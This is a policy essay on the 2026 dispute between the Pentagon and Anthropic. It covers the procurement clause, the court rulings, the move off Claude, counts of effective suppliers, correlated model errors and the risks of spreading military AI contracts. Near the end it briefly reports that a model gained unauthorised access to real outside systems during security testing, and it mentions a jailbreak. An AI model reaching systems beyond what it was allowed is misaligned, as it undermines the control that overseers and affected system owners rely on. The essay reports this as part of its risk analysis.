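Under the draft, a contractor would give the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system for any lawful purpose. The system also "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's discretionary policies, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). The second provision goes further than permitting all lawful uses, because it covers how the model responds as well as what officials may ask.

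*GSA's New AI Clause*, a commentary by another law firm, Baker Botts, points out that the clause would override conflicting commercial terms and make contractors responsible for the labs behind their products. Its example is a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the veterans' department. The company would have to certify that its AI supplier complied with every provision, even though it buys the model under a standard online agreement it can't negotiate.

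The clause would also stop labs from offering different terms to different agencies. A health department doesn't need Claude to guide autonomous weapons, so it has no reason to fight Anthropic over that limit. Under the draft, Anthropic would have to drop the limit for everyone or stop selling through GSA's contracts. If it stopped selling, the health department could lose a model it liked because of a use it never needed.

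After companies objected, GSA delayed the clause. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026) records that the agency extended the comment deadline to 3 April and left the clause out of the next update to its main price list. GSA published a revised draft on 17 June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) write in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the clause's new title refers to safeguarding data within large language models, and that the clause would still place substantial obligations on contractors. It was still a proposal when they wrote in July.

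### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. Anthropic filed both on 9 March, and the courts disagreed on almost everything.

| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 law on military information systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
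| Does Anthropic fit the law's definition of a risk? | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Did officials retaliate against its speech? | Yes | No, they acted over a contract term |
| Did it get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Outcome | For Anthropic on most claims | For the Pentagon, by two judges to one |

Judge Lin had suspended the government's actions in March, which let civilian agencies go back to Claude. In August she ruled that the designation and the two orders of 27 February were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The 2010 law covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Michael's memorandum justifying the designation warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war. But nobody disputed Anthropic's evidence that it can't reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and the government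 conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. The only remaining justification was officials' loss of trust in the company, which they had tied largely to its statements in the press. Judge Lin stressed that the Pentagon was still free to choose another vendor.

The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It reasoned that a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" weighed less than interfering with the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

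In September the court upheld the designation in an opinion written by Judge Gregory Katsas and joined by Judge Neomi Rao. In the majority's view, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority also held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company supports more regulation of AI.

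The ruling depended on how the judges read the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that these words imply hostile intent. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, for good or bad reasons, so it considered what Anthropic does regardless of motive. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law targets "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception. Under the majority's reading, she argued, a contractor becomes a risk once it can and will enforce a restriction that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, but its worry about other vendors follows from the majority's reasoning.

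The two courts' factual findings are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the danger of overly constrained models "shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. Judge Lin had found that Anthropic can't shut Claude down, but a model can refuse a request because of how it was trained, without anyone at the company intervening. In one known case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into this problem with the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Every lab's model refuses some requests, so this danger gives the Pentagon a reason to test all of them before use, but it does not explain why Anthropic alone should carry the label.

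On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing. Morse bases this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive, which is a short record to forecast from. In the meantime, the 2018 law keeps Claude out of military systems, while Judge Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's sales to civilian agencies and its unrelated business with defence contractors.

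### Rival labs, legal threats and what Anthropic kept

Competition explains part of the outcome. Hegseth told Amodei that he had other vendors, and OpenAI signed within three days. Without a rival willing to allow all lawful uses, the Pentagon would have had to accept Anthropic's two limits, go without a frontier model, or force the company to supply one.

But competition was weakest on the military's classified systems, where the dispute mattered most. In February Claude was almost the only frontier model connected to them, so for several months the next-best model was of little use there, however well it performed elsewhere. Officials acted as if they knew this. They allowed six months for the phase-out. They threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which made sense only against a supplier that the Pentagon would struggle to replace. Michael was still sending Amodei contract wording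 five days after OpenAI had signed.

The legal threats also put far more of Anthropic's revenue at risk than competition could. Losing the Pentagon as a customer would have cost it at most $200 million over two years under the July 2025 agreement, plus some sales through companies such as Palantir. Anthropic told the court that the measures together could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least ten times the value of that agreement. More than 100 business customers contacted it about the measures. One partner, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year, moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to another lab's model.

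The Pentagon can defend the designation as more than a bargaining tool. Claude reached the military inside contractors' products, so ending the direct agreement would not have removed it. A purchasing rule that covers subcontractors solves that problem, but the need for one doesn't explain why Hegseth tried to ban contractors from unrelated business with Anthropic, or why he threatened the designation before officials had assessed the risk. In his own memorandum, Michael describes a "potentially manageable" business negotiation that became an unacceptable threat as the talks went on. Claude did not change over those weeks, but Anthropic's bargaining position became public. Hegseth plainly used the threat of designation as pressure, since he tied it to a deadline for accepting all lawful uses. Judge Lin saw the designation itself as punishment, meant to make a public example of a company that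 had criticised the government, but the appeals court found no retaliation.

The threat failed to move Anthropic, which kept both limits even though it faced the loss of billions of dollars. The designation also cannot explain why OpenAI accepted all lawful uses for GenAI.mil, because OpenAI did so before Hegseth made his threat. It may have influenced later agreements, such as Google's. Trade associations told the court that their members feared similar treatment, but competition also gave labs a reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, and no public evidence separates the two effects. The next lab that wants a limit will have to consider the appeals court's ruling as well as its rivals, so the designation may help the Pentagon more in future negotiations than it did in this one.

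Anthropic also kept many government customers. Civilian agencies went back to Claude after the March injunction, and Anthropic renewed its government-wide discount in the autumn. These sales are weak evidence of bargaining power, because a limit on autonomous weapons doesn't affect a health department's work and so gives it no reason to leave. They don't show that Anthropic can impose a limit on an agency that wants to do what the limit forbids.

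Claude Mythos is a better example. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, its hacking abilities were well ahead of what others offered. According to news reports that Judge Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, soon began deploying it, while the designation was still in dispute. In terms of the earlier example, the gap between the best model and the next best had widened, and an agency that badly wanted the best one got it. Nobody has published the terms, so it is unclear whether the agency accepted Anthropic's limits.

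The administration was also not entirely aligned, according to *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026). In early September, Michael insisted that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk, a day after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had commented on the company's status. A lab rejected by one department can still hope to win over another, so it is under less pressure to give in.

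Competition let the Pentagon replace Anthropic's terms, but neither competition nor coercion changed them. The state gained suppliers that would accept its wording, but gave up the model its own officials had called exquisite.

### Who should decide what a model may do

Katsas wrote that in the American system the president and the defence secretary must decide how to balance the risks of military AI. Thayer (2026) makes a similar argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, writing for the America First Policy Institute, which is close to the Trump administration. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects when a supplier that the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses.

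People on the other side of the dispute partly share this view. Khlaaf told The Intercept that it was worrying to see private companies make decisions in warfare that are the obligations of states. Amodei accepted in his 26 February statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The remaining disagreement is about whether a lab may sell a model with conditions attached.

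If a lab may refuse to sell at all, it is hard to see why it may not set conditions when it does sell. A state that dislikes the conditions can buy elsewhere, and is no worse off than if the lab had stayed out of the market. Thayer's argument is strongest once the state depends on the model, because a condition it accepted lightly at the start can then restrict it in an emergency. Officials therefore have good reason to keep an alternative ready and to settle conditions before they install a model. In Anthropic's case, the two limits were in place from the beginning, and the Pentagon wanted to change the terms.

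"Elected governments should decide" also doesn't specify which part of the government should decide. The demand for all lawful uses came from a cabinet secretary's memorandum, not a vote in Congress. A promise to obey the law protects people only as far as the law does, and Amodei complained that surveillance law had not caught up with AI.

Critics of competition worry instead that labs will give up their safeguards to win contracts. Suppose two labs share a government contract worth $50 million a year in profit. Each would give up $20 million a year to keep a particular safeguard on its own model. Officials then offer the whole contract to any lab that drops the safeguard.

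- If both labs keep it, each earns $25 million.
- If only one drops it, that lab earns $50 million and loses something it values at $20 million, so it comes out $30 million ahead. The other earns nothing.
- If both drop it, they share the contract again, and each is left with $5 million after counting the lost safeguard.

Each lab does better by dropping the safeguard, whatever the other does. But if both drop it, each ends up with $5 million instead of the $25 million it could have had if both had kept it, and the public loses the safeguard. A lab is more tempted to drop the safeguard once a rival has, because it may reason that the forbidden use will happen anyway.

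The events of 2026 fit this pattern only in part. Google left the Maven project in 2018 after its employees protested, and eight years later it agreed to any lawful government use. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop the last two. But no lab is known to have offered looser terms to beat a rival. The Pentagon made the same demand of everyone, and OpenAI says it asked the government to offer all labs the same terms it had and to try to resolve matters with Anthropic.

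Some labs also value a safeguard too highly for bidding to make them give it up. A lab in the example that valued the safeguard at $60 million would give up the whole contract to keep it, which is roughly what Anthropic did. Employees can raise that value, because losing its best researchers would hurt a lab more than losing the contract. OpenAI worried for months about how its staff would react, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor.

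If the government set identical terms for every lab, no lab could win work by conceding more than the others. The government could write the two disputed limits into all its contracts, so that no lab would lose work by keeping them. GSA's draft clause would instead use identical terms to rule out such limits everywhere. Either way, the terms would matter more than the number of labs, and officials could change them without asking Congress unless a law prevented it.

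Anthropic's two limits also deserve different treatment. A company has no special standing to decide whether the state may use AI to watch its own citizens on a large scale, because that is a political question. But whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets is partly a technical question, and Anthropic probably knows more about that than the government does. Stating a technical limit doesn't usurp the government's authority, just as a crane manufacturer's load limit doesn't usurp the builder's. If the government replaced every supplier that stated such a limit, suppliers would soon stop stating them.

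Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies similarly warned the court in San Francisco that the measures against Anthropic could discourage open debate among the people who best understand how AI might fail. The Pentagon could keep the final decision without discouraging that debate if it let labs state without penalty what their models can't yet do safely, and required a named official to sign whenever the military went beyond that advice.

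## Do several contracts give the state several working suppliers?

A second lab protects a government only if its model runs, or could soon run, on the systems officials use. The Pentagon had contracts with four labs from July 2025, but its technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters in September 2026 that the department had been "solely reliant on one model", as Vincent reports. He meant Claude, which the department's classified systems used.

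On unclassified networks, the Pentagon's main portal for AI tools, GenAI.mil, also depended on one lab, Google. The portal launched in December 2025 with Gemini, for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026. Claude was never added, because the Pentagon had broken with Anthropic over the company's limits on use. OpenAI's model reached the portal more than 14 months after the company won its Pentagon award, and xAI's arrived more than 13 months after its own award.

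Security testing explains some of the delay. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the testing took months, so Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models is a poor guide to how long a new vendor takes to reach users. Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok have all now cleared Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

The delay gave Google a head start. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reports that the portal had almost 1.7 million users by early July, more than half the people it was meant for. All of them had started with Gemini. ChatGPT also arrived with only some of its functions (chat, files, projects and custom versions), and the Pentagon said more would follow.

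### Counting suppliers by use

A plain count of vendors treats a lab that does nearly all the work the same as one that does almost none. A better measure is to square each vendor's share of use, add the squares, and divide one by the total:

effective suppliers = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Competition authorities use the same sum of squares to judge how concentrated a market is. If three labs have 90, 5 and 5 per cent of the work, the squares of their shares (0.81, 0.0025 and 0.0025) add up to 0.815. Dividing 1 by that sum gives the government about 1.2 effective suppliers.

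| Shares of use | Vendors in use | Effective suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 3 | 1.2 |
| 80%, 20% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 3 | 1.9 |
| 25% each | 4 | 4.0 |

Officials should calculate this separately for each network or important task, because a department-wide figure can mislead. Suppose that in January 2026 half of the Pentagon's AI use was Gemini on unclassified networks and half was Claude on classified ones. The department would have had two effective suppliers overall, but only one on each network. Gemini on GenAI.mil could not have taken over from Claude, because approval for unclassified work doesn't carry over to classified networks.

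The measure also doesn't show how quickly a backup could take over. A lab with 10 per cent of the work barely raises the number of effective suppliers, but its approvals are current, its model is connected, and some staff know how to use it. It could probably take on more work within weeks, while a lab with a contract but no users might need a year. An agency doesn't have to divide its work evenly to be safe, and doing so would mean giving much of it to a worse model. It needs to give the second lab enough work to stay ready, and to know how long a full switch would take.

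Public reports give the total number of GenAI.mil users but not how usage is split among the three labs, so outsiders can't calculate the portal's current score. The Pentagon could publish the split without revealing anything about its operations.

### The move off Claude

The order to remove Claude was a fairly good test of how long a very large organisation takes to replace a model, because the order covered satisfied users as well as dissatisfied ones. If offices had been free to choose, those that found switching easiest would probably have switched first, and switching would have looked easier than it was.

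In mid-February 2026, while the two sides were still negotiating, a senior official told Axios that leaving Anthropic would require "an orderly replacement". The six-month phase-out began with President Trump's order of 27 February.

Forecasts of how long the move would take varied widely. TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic's Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* repeated an early estimate of three months or longer to find and deploy a replacement. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, said in a Reuters report of 19 March, carried by the radio station WDEZ, that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", but the magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that most of the work comes afterwards, in rewiring everything people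 have built around the old model.

Palantir's Maven was the largest example. Two people familiar with the platform told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one said that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. A workflow is a chain of automated steps in which each step uses the previous step's output. If a new model handles each unchanged step correctly 95 per cent of the time, a ten-step workflow will run correctly only about 60 per cent of the time. Engineers therefore have to test whole workflows as well as single answers.

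Security approval was another obstacle. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that software changes in the department can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. The replacements were approved faster than Saunders estimated, perhaps because he was describing whole new systems, and putting another model into Maven is a smaller change. Google and Microsoft also already had some approvals for classified work.

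Developers told Reuters that they would lose agents they had built to sift through large amounts of data. Some staff went back to querying datasets by hand in Excel. Others were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to build workflows.

A new model can also make errors that staff don't know to look for. Kahn worries that people will keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement makes different ones. Suppose both models are wrong in 5 per cent of their answers. If staff catch 80 per cent of the familiar model's errors, they miss errors in 1 per cent of all answers. If they catch only half of the new model's errors, they miss errors in 2.5 per cent. The difference should shrink as staff gain experience, but an agency would be wise to check more answers by hand in the first months after a switch.

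In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The six months ran out at the end of August. On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work had moved, that Maven had moved "months ago", and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He didn't say whether he was counting systems, users or requests. If he was counting systems, the remaining 10 per cent could have included some of the most heavily used.

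The move seems to have finished around the start of October. Acento's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Spanish dated 5 October, quotes an official saying the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Other people told the BBC that staff had still been using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence gathering until the week before. The move therefore took about seven months, roughly one month longer than the deadline allowed. The BBC could not establish why it was late.

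On 11 October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on television that Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar named OpenAI, Google and xAI as the labs now supplying the department, which also runs some open-weight models, including Nvidia's Nemotron. Application developers choose among these models.

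Sankar may be right that no operation failed because of the switch. But "no operational impact" is hard to reconcile with staff going back to Excel in March, unless he meant only that work had recovered by October. He also has a commercial interest in the claim, since he credits Palantir's commercial growth to customers' ability to choose and switch models. Neither he nor Michael gave figures comparing speed or errors before and after the switch.

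Users' opinions are also inconclusive. In March one IT contractor told Reuters that Claude "is the best" and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. By September, Michael was saying that Maven users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT. Both could be right, because the labs had released new models in between. One enthusiastic official at the September conference requires staff to run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another complained that GenAI.mil had no programming interface and that users couldn't build agents on it. A portal with three labs' models may therefore not replace Claude for the work developers valued it for most.

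Seven months probably overstates the technical difficulty, because some people delayed in the expectation that the dispute would end. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Contractors had to choose between moving quickly to another lab and removing Claude in a way that would let them bring it back.

But the Pentagon had advantages that another buyer might lack. Its most senior leaders wanted the move, its main integrator did much of the work, and Claude stayed available while staff replaced it. Kahn also described the military's Claude as more like a chatbot than an agent acting by itself. A department that lets agents run its payments or supply chains would have more to rebuild.

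The July 2025 agreements did not save the Pentagon much of this time, because the other labs still needed approvals, connections to the software that officers use, and new terms for classified networks. A seven-month switch would also be too slow for the emergency Michael feared, in which a model stops working during an operation. The next switch should be much faster now that several labs' models are in place, provided that staff use more than one.

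### Layers that all the models share

Several working models can still fail together if they depend on the same company. In Maven, every lab's model reaches officers through Palantir's software. A fault, a cyberattack or a contract dispute at Palantir could cut them all off at once. On unclassified networks, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok similarly reach users through GenAI.mil.

Suppose each lab's service is down 1 per cent of the time, the integrator's software is down 0.5 per cent of the time, and the outages are independent. With one lab, users have no service for about 131 hours a year. A second lab cuts that to about 45 hours, nearly all due to the integrator. A third lab saves less than one more hour. After the second lab, the agency would do better to spend its money on a second route to the models, such as a simple interface that doesn't run through the integrator.

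The Pentagon may no longer be able to fall back on human planners during an outage. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes in a day once took 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it in four hours. If he is right, and the Pentagon moves the other planners to different jobs, it won't have enough trained people to do the planning by hand.

Shared clouds and chips can link the labs in the same way. Claude Gov and OpenAI's models run on different companies' clouds, so a failure at one cloud wouldn't necessarily stop both. A government could save on approvals by putting every model on one cloud, but then a single failure could stop them all. Google has its own AI chips, while OpenAI and xAI rely heavily on Nvidia's. A shortage of Nvidia chips would take months to affect models already running, but a serious security flaw in the chips' software could force several vendors to take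 systems offline within days.

Officials can apply the effective-supplier measure to each of these layers. An agency that divides its requests equally among four labs but sends them all through one integrator has four effective suppliers of models and one of access.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Two labs' models can be wrong about the same things even if the labs use separate clouds and software. This matters when an agency uses one model to check another. If two models each err in 10 per cent of cases and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 1 per cent of cases. But if the second model errs in half of the cases where the first one does, both will be wrong in 5 per cent, even though each model is as accurate as before. The agency then gets much less protection from the second model than it might expect.

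*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim and colleagues, measured how similar the errors of more than 350 models were, using answers from two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. For the multiple-choice questions, it counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Leaving out questions that either model got right prevents two good models from looking alike just because both are usually right.

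On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree only a third of the time. Agreement was higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models even when they came from different developers. The best models, which a government is most likely to buy, may therefore be the least useful for checking one another.

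Shared training data could explain some of this, but so could the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although better models are more likely to choose the ones that are closer to correct. Models may therefore make the same mistake independently. The study also used test questions and CVs rather than government casework, and the labs have replaced the models of early 2025 several times since. If errors keep converging as models improve, today's leading models may be more alike than those in the study.

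The 60 per cent figure is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often the second errs when the first does. Suppose both models are wrong in 5 per cent of cases, as in the earlier example, and give the same wrong answer in 60 per cent of those. An agency that accepts an answer whenever the models agree will then accept a wrong one in 3 per cent of all cases. If errors were independent and wrong answers random, it would do so in about 0.3 per cent. The check still helps, because the first model alone would be wrong in 10 per cent of cases. However, the models disagree in 12 per cent of cases, and a person has to review each of them.

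An agency can measure this overlap with the test cases it uses to compare models. Two models that each get 100 of 1,000 cases wrong should share about 10 errors if they fail independently and 50 if their errors overlap as in the example. The agency may then prefer a slightly less accurate model as the checker. If the second model errs in 14 per cent of cases, but in only a fifth of those the first gets wrong, both are wrong in only 2 per cent of cases. But staff would have to review more disagreements, and the less accurate model would be a poorer replacement if the first lab withdrew.

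The finding about base architectures also affects how a government should count its vendors. Two integrators may sell separately branded models built from the same open-weight model. The state can then bargain with two companies, but their products will probably share many errors. A tender could require bidders to name the base model.

Shared errors can also harm people who deal with several agencies. Even if the housing office and the tax office use models from different labs, both models may misread the same person's unusual payslip. Buying from several labs doesn't replace a right to have a human official look at the case.

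A second lab helps if the first one goes bankrupt, raises its prices or withdraws its model, even if the two labs' models make exactly the same mistakes. Similar models are also easier to substitute for each other. A government should look for a model that behaves much like its current one if it wants a quick replacement, or one that behaves differently if it wants a check on errors.

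## Does spreading contracts spread dangerous capabilities?

Keeping a second or third lab's model ready protects a government if the first lab fails, but it may also put dangerous abilities in more hands. A capable model can help someone break into computer systems or design a weapon, and it may act against its makers' wishes. More contracts could add to these dangers in four ways:

- The money could help labs build more powerful models sooner.
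- More companies could hold models tuned for military work.
- Spies and criminals could have more places from which to steal model weights or research secrets.
- More rivals could cut corners on safety to stay ahead.

The labs would train frontier models for other customers anyway, so only the change that a contract makes counts.

### What $100 million a year adds

Each of the July 2025 agreements had a ceiling of $200 million, or $100 million a year if the Pentagon spent it evenly over two years. The table compares that with the four companies' revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The last column assumes revenue stays at that level for a year.

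| Business | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $100 million as a share of a year's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 0.08% |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | $10 billion | 0.25% |
| SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI | $7.6 billion | 0.33% |

Anthropic's figure is the most reliable of the three labs' because it comes from the company's filing with the US securities regulator, as summarised by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. For OpenAI, The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) relies on an unnamed source. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives a higher yearly rate, which would lower OpenAI's share to 0.2 per cent. Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reports that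 SpaceX's total also includes computing leases and the coding company Cursor, so the award would be a larger share of the revenue from xAI's own models. For Google, the cloud business is arguably the wrong comparison, since its parent, Alphabet, took in $127.58 billion in the quarter (Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026)).

Spending is a better guide than revenue to how much the money could speed up a lab. Anthropic's operating expenses were $17.5 billion in the quarter, and the Pentagon's ceiling would have added $25 million, or 0.14 per cent. If Anthropic had put all $25 million into research, and research had sped up in proportion, a year's progress would have arrived about half a day early. The same amount is 0.05 per cent of Alphabet's capital spending, which reached a record $51.4 billion that quarter (Gerut 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue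 doubles to $31 billion*).

Even half a day is an overestimate, because the Pentagon committed only about one per cent of each contract's ceiling at signing, and serving the military uses engineers and chips that a lab could use for something else. Anthropic was so short of computing power that it bought some on short-term contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones.

The money would have mattered more when the Pentagon signed. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, so $100 million was about 1.8 per cent of annualised revenue, 12 times the share in the table. That is still a small boost, and growth in sales to private customers has since made it negligible.

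But public money can greatly speed up smaller labs. Canada's December 2024 commitment of up to C$240 million for Cohere's computing exceeded the company's yearly revenue at the time, and South Korea plans to give its chosen developers at least ten times as many chips as before. A government concerned that its money will produce more powerful models has more reason to worry about funding national champions than about adding a fourth American lab to its suppliers. But these champions are well behind the frontier, so the money mostly helps them build what others already have.

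### Prestige, data and classified access

Investors and business customers may take a Pentagon contract as a sign that a lab is reliable and secure. Anthropic lost the government's approval in public, which was a rough test of how much that sign matters. The company told a court that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026, and it listed the legal fight among the risks to investors in its first share prospectus.

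But Anthropic's sales grew very fast. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that figure for the first half of 2026. Subtracting the second quarter's $11.6 billion leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, when the dispute broke out. By the third quarter, revenue was $17 billion. A judge had suspended the government's measures in March, and nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without the dispute. Still, a lab with an excellent model evidently doesn't need the Pentagon's approval to sell it. A less trusted lab might gain more from a contract.

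The military test data that the Pentagon may share under the 2025 agreements is harder for a lab to get elsewhere. Engineers can learn what to fix from a set of logistics problems that a model gets wrong, and they will remember it after the contract ends. If four labs have contracts, engineers at all four will learn this. The government has redacted too much of the contract documents for outsiders to tell whether labs may use any of this to improve the models they sell to other customers.

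Classified access gives a lab something similar, because its cleared engineers see which tasks officers use AI for and where it fails. This knowledge probably helps most with the next government sale, but some of it would also apply to ordinary products, since a model that can combine intelligence reports can also combine company records. Data and access therefore look more important than the cash, although nobody outside the government can measure them.

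### Models tuned for military work

Military tuning depends more directly on the number of contracts than the other dangers do, because a lab with no military customers has little reason to build a military version of its model. Awarding four contracts instead of one might lead to four such versions instead of one.

How much danger a tuned version adds depends on what the tuning does. The disputed version of OpenAI's contract called for models that rarely refuse a request. This kind of tuning mainly saves a thief some work, because anyone who has stolen a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing. It helps an insider more, because an insider can misuse the model without stealing or retraining anything.

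Tuning that teaches a model new skills is more worrying. If a model has learned from secret data about, for instance, weaknesses in another country's power grid, a thief who steals it gains skills they could not easily reproduce. Each extra company with such a model also means more people know how to make one.

A government can limit this spread and still keep several vendors. It could have one or two labs tune models for its most sensitive work, such as offensive hacking, and buy only ordinary models from the others. It could also keep the training examples to itself and do the tuning on its own networks, where the lab can't copy the result. A backup model from another lab would then be worse at the sensitive work until someone tuned it, so officials would need to practise tuning it before they had to rely on it.

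### The chance of a theft

Suppose each of four labs has a 5 per cent chance of having its model weights stolen in any year, and the thefts are independent. The chance that all four avoid theft is 0.95⁴, or 81.5 per cent, so the chance of at least one theft is 18.5 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for a single lab.

The chance of at least one theft across the four labs is 18.5 per cent even if the government signs no contracts, because the labs hold weights whether or not it buys from them. Buying from four labs instead of one therefore does not raise that risk almost fourfold.

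A contract matters only if it changes a lab's own risk of theft. It may raise that risk by making the lab a more attractive target or by putting copies of the weights on government networks, or lower it by requiring better security. The table shows the yearly chance of at least one theft among the four labs in each case.

| Effect of a contract on a lab's yearly risk | No contracts | One contract | Four contracts |
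|---|---|---|---|
| Rises from 5% to 6% | 18.5% | 19.4% | 21.9% |
| Stays at 5% | 18.5% | 18.5% | 18.5% |
| Falls from 5% to 3% | 18.5% | 16.8% | 11.5% |

If contracts make labs more secure, four are safer than one.

The labs' risks are unlikely to be independent, because one flaw in a widely used chip or cloud service could expose several labs at once. If each lab's risk is still 5 per cent, the chance of at least one theft is then lower than 18.5 per cent, but the chance of losing several models together is higher. The labs' security also differs, and a thief who would accept any frontier model will target the weakest lab. Better security at the other three does little to stop that thief, so a government would gain most from improving security at the weakest one.

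It is uncertain whether contracts improve security. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance only after 18 months of vetting, which must have had some effect on its security. But the Pentagon's Impact Level ratings apply to the cloud environment where officials use a model, and a lab may keep other copies of the same weights on its research computers.

Forethought suggests that if the American government set very high security standards, labs might meet them at their own expense because so much money is at stake, though it adds that the standards could be hard to audit. This reasoning works for a law that covers all of a lab's business, but not for a contract of this size. If better security raised Anthropic's operating expenses by one per cent, it would cost about $700 million a year, seven times what the Pentagon could have spent with the company. A lab might give up the contract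 rather than pay for the security.

A modest security standard could still be worthwhile. Forethought thinks centralising would do more to keep weights away from weaker thieves than from China, because a single project would also attract more determined attacks. The same probably applies to security terms in a contract, which might stop a criminal gang even if they couldn't stop a foreign intelligence service.

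The harm from a theft also depends on what the thief could have downloaded legally. The best open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so stolen weights often give a thief a head start of a few months. That could be very dangerous if the stolen model has a new ability, such as the hacking skills of Claude Mythos, but matters much less if the model is just a better writer.

### The security incidents of 2026

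The 5 per cent figure is illustrative. Anthropic's best-documented security problems of 2026 don't provide a better one, because outsiders didn't take a model's weights in any of them.

The reported jailbreak behind the June export controls involved a model that stayed on Anthropic's machines, so the company could respond by adding filters, which it could not have done to a stolen copy.

According to Nolan, Anthropic's prospectus also disclosed that a model had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security testing. No outsider reached the model's weights. If a government asks four labs to tune models for military hacking, all four will have to test them, and each set of tests is another chance for a model to access something it shouldn't.

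A lab might not notice or announce a theft, so the lack of a confirmed case in these disclosures is weak reassurance. The reporting duties in the Banks and Gillibrand bill would help.

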